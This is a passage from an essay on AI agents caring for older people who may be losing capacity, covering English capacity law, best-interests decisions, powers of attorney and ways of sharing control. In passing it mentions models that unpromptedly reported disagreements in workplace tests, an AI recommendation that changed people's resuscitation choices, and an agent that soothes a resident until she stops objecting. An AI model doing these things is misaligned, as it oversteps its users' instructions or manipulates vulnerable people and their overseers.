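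*Integration of an Automated Conversational Service Incorporating Speech Analysis in Dementia Care* (Serban, 2026) describes the plan for a British trial that began recruiting in August. The trial tests automated calls to people with dementia. The service analyses their speech and connects to the alerts that a support team already receives. The trial should show whether participants accept the calls, but it won't show how people react when an agent is the first to raise the possibility of dementia, because the participants already have a diagnosis and a support team.

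What the agent shares should depend on who receives it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent booking a medical appointment, which may need to share the user's medical history with the clinic but should not share their financial information. A bank needs to know that a payment looks wrong, but it doesn't need to know that the customer repeats herself. Banks also have their own rules for trusted contacts and for holding payments. If Ruth's daughter asks the agent how her mother is, it should always suggest that she ask Ruth. If it refused to answer only when something was wrong, her daughter could infer from the refusal that something was wrong.

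### Ruth's tablets

Suppose Ruth is now 69 and has no diagnosis. She has named no contacts and has not withdrawn her instruction to keep any diagnosis from her children. Her doctor has prescribed one blood pressure tablet a day. The agent notices that a 28-day box has run out in two weeks, and that she often mentions taking one tablet in the morning and another in the evening.

The agent should first check for simpler explanations. Ruth's doctor may have doubled the dose, or the agent's own reminders may be confusing her. If it finds none, it should tell Ruth what it has noticed and suggest that she ring the pharmacist today and get a dispenser that releases one dose a day. If she does, the agent doesn't need to tell anyone else.

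Ruth's instruction mentions only a diagnosis, which she doesn't have, but using that to justify telling her daughter about the tablets would exploit a loophole, because her daughter would probably guess the rest. The instruction doesn't cover the pharmacist or the doctor, so the agent can ask Ruth whether it may message them. It would only need to tell them that the box ran out early and that she may be taking a double dose.

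Suppose Ruth tells the agent to keep quiet because she is sure she takes one tablet a day. Competent adults may ignore medical advice, but Ruth isn't choosing to take a double dose, because she doesn't believe she is taking one. If she understands the evidence and still wants the agent to keep quiet, it should. If she has forgotten the conversation by evening and takes another tablet, her refusal counts for much less.

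The procedure gives no clear answer here. A double dose might make Ruth faint and break a hip tonight, or do nothing for months. Cheon and colleagues would allow companies to report a planned attack without knowing its date, if the preparations are concrete and a human has confirmed the danger. Ruth's empty boxes are concrete too, but the same argument could justify reporting a man for smoking. On balance, the agent should tell her doctor about the tablets and tell Ruth that it has done so. The doctor can assess whether she is able to make this decision and, if she is, has a duty not to tell her children.

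If the tablets were a blood thinner, a double dose could cause serious bleeding, and the agent should get medical help the same day whether or not Ruth agrees. It should involve her daughter only if nobody else can reach Ruth in time, and then tell the daughter only about the tablets.

It's also unclear what to do when a user removes a contact. Suppose Ruth has named her friend Margaret as her only contact, then deletes her one evening because she thinks Margaret is stealing. Ruth may be confused or she may be right. The agent should immediately stop sending Margaret anything and ask Ruth again on a better day, but until then Ruth has no one listed. Naming two contacts from the start would reduce the problem.

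Driving is harder still, because other people could be killed. If Ruth drifts out of her lane twice in a week, the agent should tell her and remind her of any duty to report a condition that affects her driving. If she keeps driving, the case for telling her doctor without consent is stronger than it was for the tablets, because the other people at risk haven't agreed to it. But healthy drivers also drift out of their lanes, and neither the law nor any of these companies has set how many mistakes an agent should treat as a serious and imminent danger.

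## How is capacity tested, and how are decisions then made in a person's best interests?

If the agent tells Ruth's doctor about the tablets, the doctor has to find out whether she can make that decision herself. In England and Wales the doctor would follow the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which sets out a test of capacity and a checklist for making decisions for people who fail it. An AI agent could prepare most of the material for both, but a human still has to judge whether Ruth has capacity and what is best for her.

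### The starting assumptions

Section 1 of the Act has five principles:

1. Assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that they don't.
2. Take all practicable steps to help them decide before concluding that they can't.
3. Don't conclude that they can't merely because their decision is unwise.
4. If they do lack capacity, act in their best interests.
5. Before acting, consider whether something less restrictive would work as well.

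Anyone who claims Ruth lacks capacity has to show that this is more likely than not. A flag from a decline detector does not meet that standard, because most flags are wrong.

An agent can give much of this help itself. It can read a letter aloud, put it in simpler words, or bring the question up in the morning if Ruth is sharper then. But it also selects the facts, and Ruth may never know what it left out. Whoever assesses her should be able to see exactly what the agent showed her.

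The rule about unwise decisions matters for software too. If Ruth starts giving a tenth of her pension to a donkey sanctuary, an agent that compares her with typical customers will probably mark the payments as abnormal, even if she is giving the money simply because she likes donkeys.

Some organisations have taken the assumption of capacity to mean that they need not check it. *Capacity, presumptions and doubts* (2026), published by Mental Capacity Law and Policy, a website run by the barrister Alex Ruck Keene, covers a September Court of Appeal ruling on this. A London council had assessed the care needs of a young man, T, who has autism, ADHD and a personality disorder, according to Local Government Lawyer. The council did not test his capacity, and a High Court judge accepted this because the law presumed he had it.

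The Court of Appeal disagreed, holding that whenever there is reason to doubt the person's capacity, a qualified professional must assess it before the council finishes assessing their needs. One of Lord Justice Baker's reasons was that a council must respect an adult's refusal of a needs assessment only if the adult has capacity to refuse. The ruling doesn't bind AI companies, but an agent could sensibly work the same way. Specific evidence that Ruth can't make a decision is a reason to help her get an assessment. Until then, the agent should keep treating her as able to decide, except in the kind of emergency described earlier.

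### The four abilities

Under section 3, a person can't make a decision if they are unable to do one or more of four things: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a choice. Under section 2, the inability must also result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which can be temporary.

The threshold for capacity is lower than people often expect. Ruth needs to understand only a simple explanation and remember it briefly, and she may communicate her decision by any means, including gestures. If she makes a decision at eleven and has forgotten the conversation by three, she could still have had capacity when she decided. An agent can remind her what she decided and why, ideally in her own recorded words.

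The information relevant to a decision includes the likely consequences of each choice and of not choosing. Solicitors Journal's *London Borough of Camden v BW* (2026) describes a June 2026 case in which an experienced psychiatrist had assessed a 27-year-old autistic woman. No other expert contradicted the assessment, but the Court of Protection, which hears disputes about capacity, found it inadequate because the psychiatrist hadn't explored with her the possibility of losing her placement. An agent could list the consequences for a human assessor to check, and record which ones the assessor discussed.

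Weighing is the hardest ability to judge. *CT (Capacity), Re* (Theis, 2025) considered whether a man in his fifties, known as CT, had the capacity to decide to leave hospital. He had a childhood head injury and a long history of living on the streets. Professionals assessed him nine times over nine months. Five assessments concluded that he lacked capacity and three that he had it. In the ninth, the doctors disagreed with the social workers.

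The first judge found that CT lacked capacity, partly because he couldn't weigh the fact that his mental impairments affected his decisions. The Official Solicitor, who represents people unable to conduct their own case, argued that this was circular, since it used CT's impairment to explain why he couldn't weigh his impairment. Almost anyone with poor insight would fail such a test. The Official Solicitor also argued that the judge had asked the questions in the wrong order. The Supreme Court had held in 2021 that an assessor must first ask whether the person can make the decision, and only then whether an impairment is the reason they can't. Mrs Justice Theis allowed the appeal.

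An agent that already suspects dementia could easily make the same mistake by reading every odd answer as a symptom. Its suspicion might help explain why Ruth can't weigh something, but it doesn't show that she can't.

As Theis recounts, the Court of Appeal held in 2024 that when someone understands information but doesn't believe it, the disbelief alone doesn't settle whether they have capacity. But if someone rejects an objectively verifiable medical consensus, they may be unable to use or weigh it. Ruth's certainty that she takes one tablet a day raises a similar problem, though an empty box is weaker evidence than a medical consensus.

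### Capacity interviews

The best-known structured interview is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, which Thomas Grisso, Paul Appelbaum and a colleague published in 1997. It takes about twenty minutes. The clinician explains the illness and the proposed treatment, then asks the patient to repeat the explanation in their own words, say whether they think it applies to them, compare the options and choose. The clinician scores understanding out of 6, appreciation out of 4, reasoning out of 8 and expressing a choice out of 2. The interview has no pass mark because how much ability a person needs depends on the decision.

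Unlike Northern Ireland's law, English law does not separately require a person to "appreciate" the information. Assessors in England treat a failure to appreciate it as a problem with understanding or weighing it.

In the original study, trained raters who scored the same interviews agreed closely. Their agreement was 0.99 for understanding, 0.91 for reasoning and 0.87 for appreciation, where 1 is perfect agreement. In a 2005 British study by Ruth Cairns and colleagues, two interviewers separately saw 55 psychiatric inpatients, using the tool alongside an ordinary clinical interview. Agreement between their yes-or-no judgments of capacity was 0.82, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

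Doctors without such a structure can do much worse. In 1997 Daniel Marson and colleagues showed five experienced American doctors videos of capacity interviews. The doctors agreed 98 per cent of the time about healthy older people, but only 56 per cent about people with mild Alzheimer's, for whom an assessment matters most because their capacity is often in doubt.

However, two interviewers can agree and still be wrong, because a fluent patient can mislead them both. There is no independent way to find out who really has capacity.

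An agent could ask the questions, transcribe the answers and point out when the clinician has skipped a risk. It should not score Ruth based on these figures, because they come from trained humans. It also should not rehearse the answers with her the night before, because the clinician would then be testing what she had rehearsed rather than her capacity.

### The best-interests checklist

If Ruth lacks capacity to make a decision, someone else makes it by working through section 4 of the Act. That person may be a carer, a nurse, a social worker or someone holding her power of attorney, depending on the decision.

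| Step | What the person deciding must do | What the agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid assumptions | Not rely merely on her age, appearance, condition or behaviour | Only record the reasons, so that others can challenge them |
| Consider recovery | Ask whether she may regain capacity, and when | Prepare a list of recent infections, new medicines and better days; set a reminder to ask again |
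| Involve her | Help her take part as fully as possible | Carry out much of this: explain the options, ask on several days, pass on her exact words |
| Consider her wishes and feelings | Look at past and present ones, especially anything she wrote while she had capacity | Prepare a dated list, including the ones that conflict |
| Consider her beliefs and values | Ask what would have influenced her | Prepare examples from her life |
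| Consult | Take account of the views of anyone she named, her carers, her attorney and any court-appointed deputy, where practicable and appropriate | Prepare the contact list, arrange calls and record the replies |
| Decide | Weigh everything | Only record the decision and the human's reasons |

There is one extra rule for life-sustaining treatment: the person deciding must not be motivated by a wish to bring about the patient's death.

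An agent can compile a file that looks complete but is one-sided. An agent with ten years of Ruth's emails will find far more evidence of her past wishes than of her present ones, which she may express by pushing a plate away. The person deciding should observe Ruth as well as read the file. A later section covers the further problems with using AI to predict what she would have chosen.

According to the government's explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, nobody needs to consult the family about everyday matters such as what to watch on television, but consultation is necessary for a series of minor decisions that together become significant. An agent makes minor decisions all day. If it reorders the same ready meals and declines every invitation that Ruth doesn't answer, it may have changed how she lives within a year without anyone having decided on the change. It could count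 such decisions and show the pattern to a human every month.

*Best interests decision making*, from NICE, the body that issues guidance to English health services, lists what a good record contains. This includes the decision in question, the steps taken to help the person make it, evidence for each part of the capacity assessment, the person's wishes, the choices offered to them, and the final decision with reasons. An agent could draft nearly all of it, but the reasons have to come from whoever made the decision.

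The Act protects a carer from liability only if they took reasonable steps to establish whether the person lacked capacity, and reasonably believed both that the person lacked it and that the act was in the person's best interests. Simply following an AI agent's judgement would be a poor defence. People also seem to want a human involved. *Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales* (Pruski, Rollings and Withers, 2026) describes four focus groups with a total of 21 people, including healthcare staff, students and retirees. All four groups wanted human oversight of medical AI, though the sample was small and the discussions were about healthcare in general.

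### How much the person's wishes count

According to the explanatory notes, no factor on the checklist takes priority over another, and best interests is an objective test rather than a guess at what the person would have chosen. Judges have since moved the test closer to the person's own view.

The main case is *Aintree University Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust v James* (Hale, 2013). David James, a musician in his late sixties, had spent months on a ventilator and no longer had capacity, though he still recognised his wife and enjoyed visits. His doctors wanted permission to withhold three treatments, including resuscitation, if he got worse. His family thought he would want to keep fighting.

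The first judge refused permission. The Court of Appeal granted it after Mr James had deteriorated further, and he died ten days later. The Supreme Court held that the first judge had understood the law correctly, but that the Court of Appeal had reached the right result on the new medical evidence. Lady Hale wrote that the purpose of the test is "to consider matters from the patient's point of view". Decision-makers must consider welfare in the widest sense and ask what this patient's attitude is or would be, rather than what a reasonable patient would want.

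But the patient's wishes don't automatically decide the matter. Lady Hale pointed out that patients with capacity can't always have what they want either. A patient's past views might have changed under the strain of illness.

She gave the example that it can't be in a patient's best interests to get food they dislike if equally nutritious food is available. By the same reasoning, if Ruth lacks capacity to choose whether to eat chicken, her present enjoyment of it counts, but so do her years as a vegetarian. The Act doesn't specify which counts for more.

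Later judges have often given a person's wishes great weight. In a 2015 case, Mr Justice Peter Jackson refused to let a hospital amputate the infected foot of a 73-year-old man who was likely to die without the operation. The man lacked capacity because of a long-standing mental illness, but he was firmly against the amputation. The judge wrote that losing capacity is not an "off-switch" for a person's rights. In 2016, in the case of Paul Briggs, a police officer with a severe brain injury, Mr Justice Charles held that if a court can be sure enough what someone would have wanted, those wishes should generally outweigh even the presumption in favour of keeping them alive.

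How much weight the person's wishes carry depends on the case. In 2009 Mr Justice Munby listed the factors that matter, including how close the person is to having capacity, how strongly and consistently they hold the view, how much being overruled would upset them, and whether the wish is sensible and workable. An agent is well placed to give evidence on consistency. "She refused on eleven of the twelve days I asked" is more useful to a judge than "she always refuses". Unlike these wishes, valid advance refusals of treatment under sections 24 to 26 bind doctors.

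The checklist also applies to doctors' clinical decisions. In March 2026 the Court of Appeal held that a hospital couldn't treat stopping a patient's dialysis as a purely clinical matter, as Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Is there space for clinical decision-making in relation to incapacitated adults?* (2026) explains. If the family and doctors still disagree about life-sustaining treatment after discussing it, the NHS must go to court, though the court can't force doctors to give treatment they consider inappropriate. By May the hospital trust had asked the Supreme Court for permission to appeal, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026).

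### The 2026 judgment on liberty

People who can't weigh up where to live may still know whether they like the place they live in. On 2 June 2026 the Supreme Court gave such feelings much more legal weight, a decision that appalled disability charities.

The case concerned Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights. If a care arrangement is a "deprivation of liberty", the resident gets independent assessors, a representative and a way to challenge the arrangement in court. Under the 2014 *Cheshire West* ruling, the test was whether the person was under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. Being happy there made no difference, because lawyers understood the ruling to mean that someone without capacity couldn't consent.

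All seven justices overruled it. According to the UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), no single factor is decisive. Courts must consider the type, duration, effects and purpose of the restrictions, how staff apply them, how normal the home is, and whether the person objects. In difficult cases, a prison cell is a useful comparison. A person without legal capacity can give "valid consent" if they are aware enough of their living arrangements to know and communicate whether they are happy with them.

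Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026), in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)*, report the justices' view that a person's expressed attitude carries "significant, indeed usually decisive weight", whether they accept or object. The justices also wrote that even silence can count as consent if the person understands their situation and has had a realistic chance to object, though it counts for less if they are taking sedatives that could suppress objections. Where there is serious doubt, nobody should infer consent.

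The judgment changes who gets the liberty safeguards. It leaves the test of capacity and the best-interests checklist as they were.

Mencap, Mind and the National Autistic Society had argued against the change in court. In a joint statement published by Mind, *'The biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation'*, they warned that potentially hundreds of thousands of people would lose independent checks, and that the law might now treat passivity as consent. They gave the example of an older person with advanced dementia living at home under physical restraint and sedation, with no outside checks. Their barrister, Oliver Lewis, said in the International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people* that some people might seem to consent because they depend on their carers and are afraid to say what they want. Wells (2026), in *The Discipline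 of Reasons*, says the ruling arguably permits a breach of Magna Carta's guarantee against unlawful detention.

The justices considered the need for regular reviews but did not think it a good reason to stretch the meaning of detention. They also thought it arbitrary to disregard everyone's views because some people struggle to express theirs. Mental Health Law Online's *AGNI summary* (2026; AGNI is lawyers' shorthand for the case) reports that Buckinghamshire Disability Service called the charities' reaction "kneejerk" and said it was too early to tell.

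There is a strong case for respecting what people say they want, but the independent visits were one of the main ways of finding that out. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West* (2026) reproduces passages in which the justices acknowledged how difficult it can be to know whether someone agrees with their care. In its guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), the Department of Health and Social Care tells staff that compliance isn't automatically consent, that finding out someone's wishes may take several visits, and that they should refer doubtful cases. By September the department had still not published the fuller guidance it had promised, according to 39 Essex Chambers.

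Early rulings give the charities some reason to worry. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *AGNI* (2026) reports one about AR, a 25-year-old man with a learning disability and autism. Judge Burrows accepted that AR would never be free to leave, wherever he lived, but still found that he wasn't confined in the legal sense. Burrows also warned that comparisons with prison could let very restrictive homes escape scrutiny because they have no bars on the windows. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) reports that in October he considered what protection such people have under Article 8, the right to private life.

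An agent could help by recording objections that visitors miss. A resident might tell an assessor in the afternoon that everything is lovely, but ask her agent most nights to book a taxi home. The assessor should know about these requests. But if the care home supplies the agent, its manager may not want them recorded. And an agent that soothes her every night until she stops asking could make her seem calm, which an assessor might mistake for consent.

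### The UN convention

A more radical objection is that nobody should apply a best-interests test at all. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which the UK ratified in 2009, requires states to recognise that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and to provide safeguards that respect the person's "rights, will and preferences".

In 2014 the committee that monitors the convention concluded that tests like the English one discriminate. Other adults can make terrible decisions without first proving that they can weigh information. The committee wants states to help people decide instead of deciding for them. If nobody can work out what a person wants, even after significant effort, the committee says others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, not on the person's best interests.

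Defenders of the Act reply that will and preferences can conflict. The psychiatrist George Szmukler distinguishes a person's will, meaning their lasting commitments, from the preferences they express at a given moment. A woman with delirium who pulls out her drip may have a lifelong will to survive. Someone has to decide which to follow, and calling that decision "interpretation" doesn't remove their power over her and might make it harder to see and challenge. When Australia and Canada ratified the convention, both declared that they read it as allowing some decisions on a person's behalf. British judges must in any case apply the Act, because Parliament hasn't made the convention part of domestic law.

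The reply works well for delirium but less well for someone who calmly wants the same thing every day. The Law Commission, which advises on reform of English law, recommended in 2017 that decision-makers give particular weight to the person's wishes, but Parliament left this out when it amended the Act in 2019. That change would have answered much of the objection without abandoning the people whom support can't help. Under both the committee's view and the Act's second principle, an agent's first job is to explain, remind and pass on the person's words.

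### Should Ruth be able to refuse a home carer?

Suppose Ruth is now 71 and has been diagnosed with mild dementia. She is forgetful but as articulate as ever. In two months she has let three pans boil dry and lost six kilos, mostly because she forgets lunch. A council social worker offers a carer for an hour each lunchtime. Ruth tells the agent to reply that she doesn't want a stranger in her kitchen.

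The agent should send the reply, because Ruth is presumed to have capacity. It should also ask whether she would talk to the social worker, and whether it may tell them about the pans. The social worker can't just write "declined" and close the file. Since the September ruling, someone qualified has to assess Ruth first if there is reason to doubt that she can make this decision.

The question is only whether she can decide if a carer should come at lunchtime. In an earlier case, Theis set out what someone needs to understand about care, including what help they need, who would provide it, what might happen without it, and that they can complain if carers treat them badly. They don't need to know how the funding works. The agent can put these points on one page, with a photograph of the last pan, for the social worker to check.

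Ruth might say, "I know about the pans. I'd rather live on sandwiches than have someone fussing round me." She has understood the risk and weighed it against something she values, so she has capacity. Her refusal stands, even if it horrifies her daughter. The agent can offer to order sandwiches and a hob that switches itself off.

Or she might say that she has never burned a pan. The social worker shows her the photograph, and she agrees that it is her kitchen. Five minutes later she says again that it never happened. Forgetting wouldn't matter if she had remembered the fact long enough to decide. But if she forgets it every time before she can use it, even with the photograph in front of her, she probably lacks capacity for this decision.

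Being articulate can mislead an assessor in a third way. Some people with damage to the front of the brain can explain very well what they ought to do, but then don't do it. Ruth may say that she always sets a timer. An assessor who visits for an hour can't check that, but the agent's log may show that she hasn't set one since March. If she repeatedly fails to do what she describes, and can't take this into account when someone points it out, that is strong evidence that she can't weigh the risk. The log still needs checking, because she may be using an egg timer that the agent can't detect.

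If Ruth does lack capacity, the social worker goes through the checklist. A urine infection might have made her worse, in which case the decision should wait if it safely can. She has prized her independence since her husband died, and she refused the carer on nine of the ten days the agent asked. On the tenth she asked whether the carer could be someone who likes gardening. Her daughter wants carers twice a day, and her friend Margaret thinks Ruth would accept one if it were always the same person.

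On those facts, imposing a daily carer straight away would be wrong. The new hob removes most of the fire risk, and a delivered lunch, with a phone call to remind her to eat it, may stop her losing weight. If it doesn't, the next step is a two-week trial with one carer, ideally one who gardens. A judge took a comparable approach in 2014 for Manuela Sykes, an 89-year-old former political campaigner with dementia who wanted to leave her care home. He approved a one-month trial of living in her own flat, despite the risks.

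If the trial goes ahead, Ruth may well tell the agent on the second morning to cancel the carer. The agent should leave the visit in the calendar and pass her objection to the social worker the same day, in her own words. Her instructions about everything else still stand, because the finding that she lacks capacity covers only the lunchtime visits.

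## Who directs the agent when its user no longer can?

A human should direct the agent, and the user should choose that person in advance. Most legal systems already allow this through a durable or lasting power of attorney. An AI agent can't hold such a power, but it can influence the person who does, and it may have the best record of what the user wanted.

### How authority lapses

In law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), an influential summary of American case law, defines agency as a relationship in which both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. If Ruth asks a neighbour to sell her car and he agrees a price with a buyer, she has to honour it.

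Dementia undermines a person's control over their agent. Meiklejohn explains the traditional reasoning that someone who can't understand an agent's acts can't approve or reject them, so the agent should no longer have authority. Ordinary powers of attorney therefore lapsed when the person lost capacity, though in many cases courts upheld what the agent had done.

The rule could be harsh on agents who didn't know their principal had lost capacity. According to *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?*, the previous Restatement gave loss of capacity the same effect as death, which generally ended the agent's authority even if the agent had no notice of it. In *Yonge v Toynbee*, a 1910 English case, a firm of solicitors had to pay the other side's costs because their client had lost capacity without their knowing.

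The current Restatement is less strict. Agents keep their authority until they have notice that the principal won't regain capacity, or that a court has found the principal incapable. Even then, it ends only for acts the principal can no longer do, so Ruth's neighbour might lose the authority to sell her house but keep the authority to buy her groceries.

Hook and Johnson (2009), in *The Virginia Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, trace the durable power, the exception to these rules, to a 1954 Virginia statute. By 2009 every state had such a statute. At first the document had to state that the power survived incapacity. Under a 2006 model law, a power is durable unless the document states otherwise.

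England and Wales have separate lasting powers of attorney for money and for health and care. The person appointed, called the attorney, need not be a lawyer and must register the document with the Office of the Public Guardian before using it. A health attorney can make a decision only when the person who appointed them lacks the capacity to make it.

Under Florida law (*Fla. Stat. 709.2109*), a court petition about the principal's incapacity suspends the attorney's authority even under a durable power of attorney, though usually not if the attorney is the principal's spouse, parent, child or grandchild. An AI agent working for a suspended attorney would have to stop taking that attorney's instructions the same day.

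### Why software can't be the attorney

The Restatement's definition of agency requires the agent to consent, and its commentary classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act requires an attorney to be an adult or, for financial matters only, a trust corporation, which is a company that meets legal conditions for managing other people's property. The American model law also requires the attorney to be a person. Hook and Johnson point out that a power of attorney can be an electronic document, so Ruth's AI agent could store hers, but it could not act as her attorney.

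Attorneys also have to answer for what they do. *Agentic AI Part II*, from the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, notes that AI agents can't pay damages or appear in court. *AI Agents are not ready* argues that they also can't fulfil a human agent's duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience. It also objects that the model's trainers, the companies hosting the model, the app's developers and the user all shape what an AI agent does, so it's unclear whose agent it is. Kolt (2026) doubts that monitoring and enforcement will work well on systems that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret.

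But a trust corporation, which isn't human either, can hold a power of attorney because it has money and staff and a court can hold it to account. A legislature could in principle require the same of a company that offered an AI attorney.

Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*. Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which calls such laws premature. Missouri's *HB 1769* would define "person" to exclude AI for all purposes under state law.

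Ohio's bill has the closest connection to powers of attorney. It would bar AI systems from marrying, running companies, owning property and bearing liability (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). Its sponsor told Fox News that the marriage ban was meant to keep AI from taking on a spouse's legal powers, such as holding power of attorney or making medical decisions. The bill was still in a House committee in April 2026.

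These bills would stop Ruth from appointing her AI agent, which she already can't do, but they wouldn't stop her daughter, as attorney, from using one. They also don't settle what should happen to an agent that is already running when its user loses capacity.

### The agent that keeps running

American electronic-transactions law treats what software does as the act of the person using it, so if Ruth's agent orders a sofa, Ruth has bought it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, covers programs that act without anyone reviewing each step. Two such programs can form a binding contract even if no human knew about it. A federal law from 2000 has a similar rule for acts legally attributable to the person they bind.

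These statutes leave her capacity to ordinary contract law. In England, a contract binds a person without capacity unless the other side knew, or should have known, about the incapacity. A furniture salesman might notice that Ruth has asked the price four times. If her AI agent places a normal-looking order on a website, the seller sees no such sign, so she may lose a protection she would have had in the shop.

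It's also unclear whether Ruth's incapacity ends the agent's authority. If courts apply agency law by analogy, that authority ends once there is notice of her incapacity. If they treat the agent as a tool, like a standing order at the bank, it has no authority to lose and keeps running until someone stops it. Even under agency law, sellers who have no reason to doubt the agent's authority could hold Ruth to deals it makes after its authority ends.

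Under a Washington State statute, a person's incapacity doesn't end even a non-durable power of attorney for someone who acts in good faith without actual knowledge of the incapacity. That is fair to a neighbour who has been abroad and hasn't heard. If courts gave AI companies the same protection, a company that never checked its users for signs of decline might be less exposed to liability than one that did.

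Once a professional has found that Ruth can't manage her money, the agent should keep up the payments she set up while she was well, because stopping them all could leave her without heating. It should refuse new contracts, gifts and larger purchases until someone with authority takes over. It shouldn't impose these limits based only on its own suspicion that she is declining.

Ruth's daughter will probably be tempted to log in with her mother's password. AI companies' terms generally forbid sharing accounts, but the bigger problem is that the agent can't tell which of them is using it. It would record the daughter's views as Ruth's, and a year later nobody could tell whose views were whose. The daughter needs her own login, with her instructions stored under her own name.

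In most American states an attorney can also ask a company for the user's data, but gets the content of private messages only if the power of attorney expressly covers it. It isn't clear whether conversations with an AI agent count as messages. Ruth can avoid the argument by stating in her power of attorney who may read her conversations with the agent.

### Roboagents

*The Roboagents Are Coming!*, an essay in the *Hastings Center Report*, discusses chatbots authorised to make medical decisions for people who lose capacity, which it calls "roboagents". A roboagent could be a personal AI companion the patient has used for years, or a chatbot with no training on the patient's values. The essay describes tensions over autonomy, bias, consent, family trust and physicians' well-being, and calls for legal clarity.

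An AI companion that Ruth has used for years may have shaped the views it reports as hers. A chatbot that has no information about her would decide from its training data, which may reflect how other people value life with dementia. A daughter who learns that the software decided to stop treatment may never accept the decision, and the doctor has to carry it out and face her.

Consent is difficult because the company may replace the model behind Ruth's agent several times before she needs it, and she can't reconsider the appointment after losing capacity. Human surrogates change too, but they don't usually change suddenly and without notice.

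The case for AI surrogates is strongest for people with no family or friends to decide for them. Medical Futility Blog's *Robot Surrogates* (2026) notes that a hospital committee, a single doctor or a public guardian, all strangers to the patient, may make the decision instead. It asks whether an AI surrogate should only guide that stranger, set a default choice or make the decision itself.

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025) had 15 people in Singapore train an AI proxy on five scenarios about resuscitation. Six couldn't name a human they trusted to act as their proxy, although the participants were volunteers with an average age of 53, not a representative sample of the population. Kenny Choo, who led the work, said in Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* that for a growing number of people the real choice is "AI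 versus nothing, or a stranger who has never met them". Whether such a proxy accurately predicts someone's choices is a separate question.

The argument is good, but it isn't enough to justify a roboagent. In England, when a patient without capacity has no family or friends to consult about serious medical treatment, the NHS must normally bring in an independent mental capacity advocate. The advocate is a stranger whose job includes finding out what the patient would have wanted. Ruth's AI agent could give the advocate ten years of evidence about her wishes in an afternoon, and a human would still be responsible for the decision.

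University of Miami's *Putting AI to the Test* describes a study in which five models were asked whether a chatbot could serve as a medical surrogate. Four responses rejected the idea and the fifth changed the subject. The human ethicist in the study was more open to it, if the chatbot conveyed the patient's likely wishes and not its own opinion.

### Three ways to share control

Suppose Ruth's daughter has power of attorney for her. She could use the AI agent purely as a tool, or as an adviser that may object when her instructions conflict with Ruth's. Or the agent could make the decisions, with a human approving them.

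| | Attorney's tool | Adviser that can object | Decision-maker with human sign-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the choice | The attorney | The attorney, after seeing any objection | The agent proposes, and a human approves or rejects |
| Who can change the instructions | The attorney | The attorney, except for Ruth's recorded wishes | The human who signs off, except for Ruth's recorded wishes |
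| Who can inspect the log | The attorney, and a court if there is a dispute | The attorney and a reviewer Ruth chose | The human who signs off, the reviewer and the court |
| Who can switch the agent off | The attorney | The attorney, but the reviewer hears about it and the log survives | The human who signs off or the reviewer |

The answers for the tool follow fairly directly from the attorney's existing powers, while those for the other two are proposals. In all three cases, Ruth still directs the agent on anything she has the capacity to decide, and the company can change or withdraw the model.

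Treating the agent as the attorney's tool is the simplest option and makes it obvious who is responsible. However, if Ruth's daughter deletes the instruction about care homes, nobody else will know it existed. A dishonest attorney could use the agent to hide theft, and even an honest attorney will tend to keep the instructions that suit her.

The adviser role fits best with attorneys' existing duties. Under the American model law, an attorney must follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as the attorney actually knows them. If the agent shows Ruth's daughter what her mother said about care homes, the daughter will find it hard to claim later that she didn't know. She can still move Ruth into one, because circumstances change and Ruth may no longer be safe at home, but the objection stays on file.

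The reviewer needs to be someone other than the attorney, such as Ruth's friend Margaret or a solicitor. Ruth should also decide which objections the agent sends to the reviewer straight away. These should probably include objections to selling the house but not to a change of breakfast cereal. Without such limits, the agent might report every disagreement, as some models did unprompted in the workplace tests.

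The safety of sign-off depends on how carefully the human reviews each proposal. A tired daughter who gets thirty proposals a week will approve nearly all of them. The agent can also change her mind. In nine of the 75 decisions in Sim and colleagues' study, the AI recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person then agreed that its recommendation matched what they wanted. If an AI can change people's minds about their own resuscitation, it may also change a relative's mind about someone else's.

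The adviser arrangement looks best for someone with a trustworthy relative. Sign-off is more defensible for a patient who has no one, provided that the person signing has few enough cases to read each one properly.

Ruth should be able to switch off some of what the agent does, but not all of it. If she can no longer manage her money, the agent shouldn't act on a sudden order to stop paying the gas bill. But she can dislike having a microphone in her bedroom without understanding a power of attorney, so if she tells the agent to stop listening there, it should stop and tell her daughter that it has.

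### What users and relatives want

Chang and colleagues found that people's views on control depended on how they saw their own health. Healthy older adults wanted an agent that stayed in the background and followed their instructions. Many participants with memory problems wanted a more active agent that would speak up for them when they no longer could and coordinate with their carers. Many carers wanted the final say, though one husband thought a sufficiently intelligent agent should take part in decisions.

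A 70-year-old woman with memory problems wanted the agent included in her legal paperwork, alongside her end-of-life instructions. She expected it to give her lawyer, doctors and financial adviser the information they needed to decide for her. That role is closer to an adviser's than to a roboagent's. A 69-year-old man imagined the family meeting first without the agent, to sort out their disagreements, then again with it.

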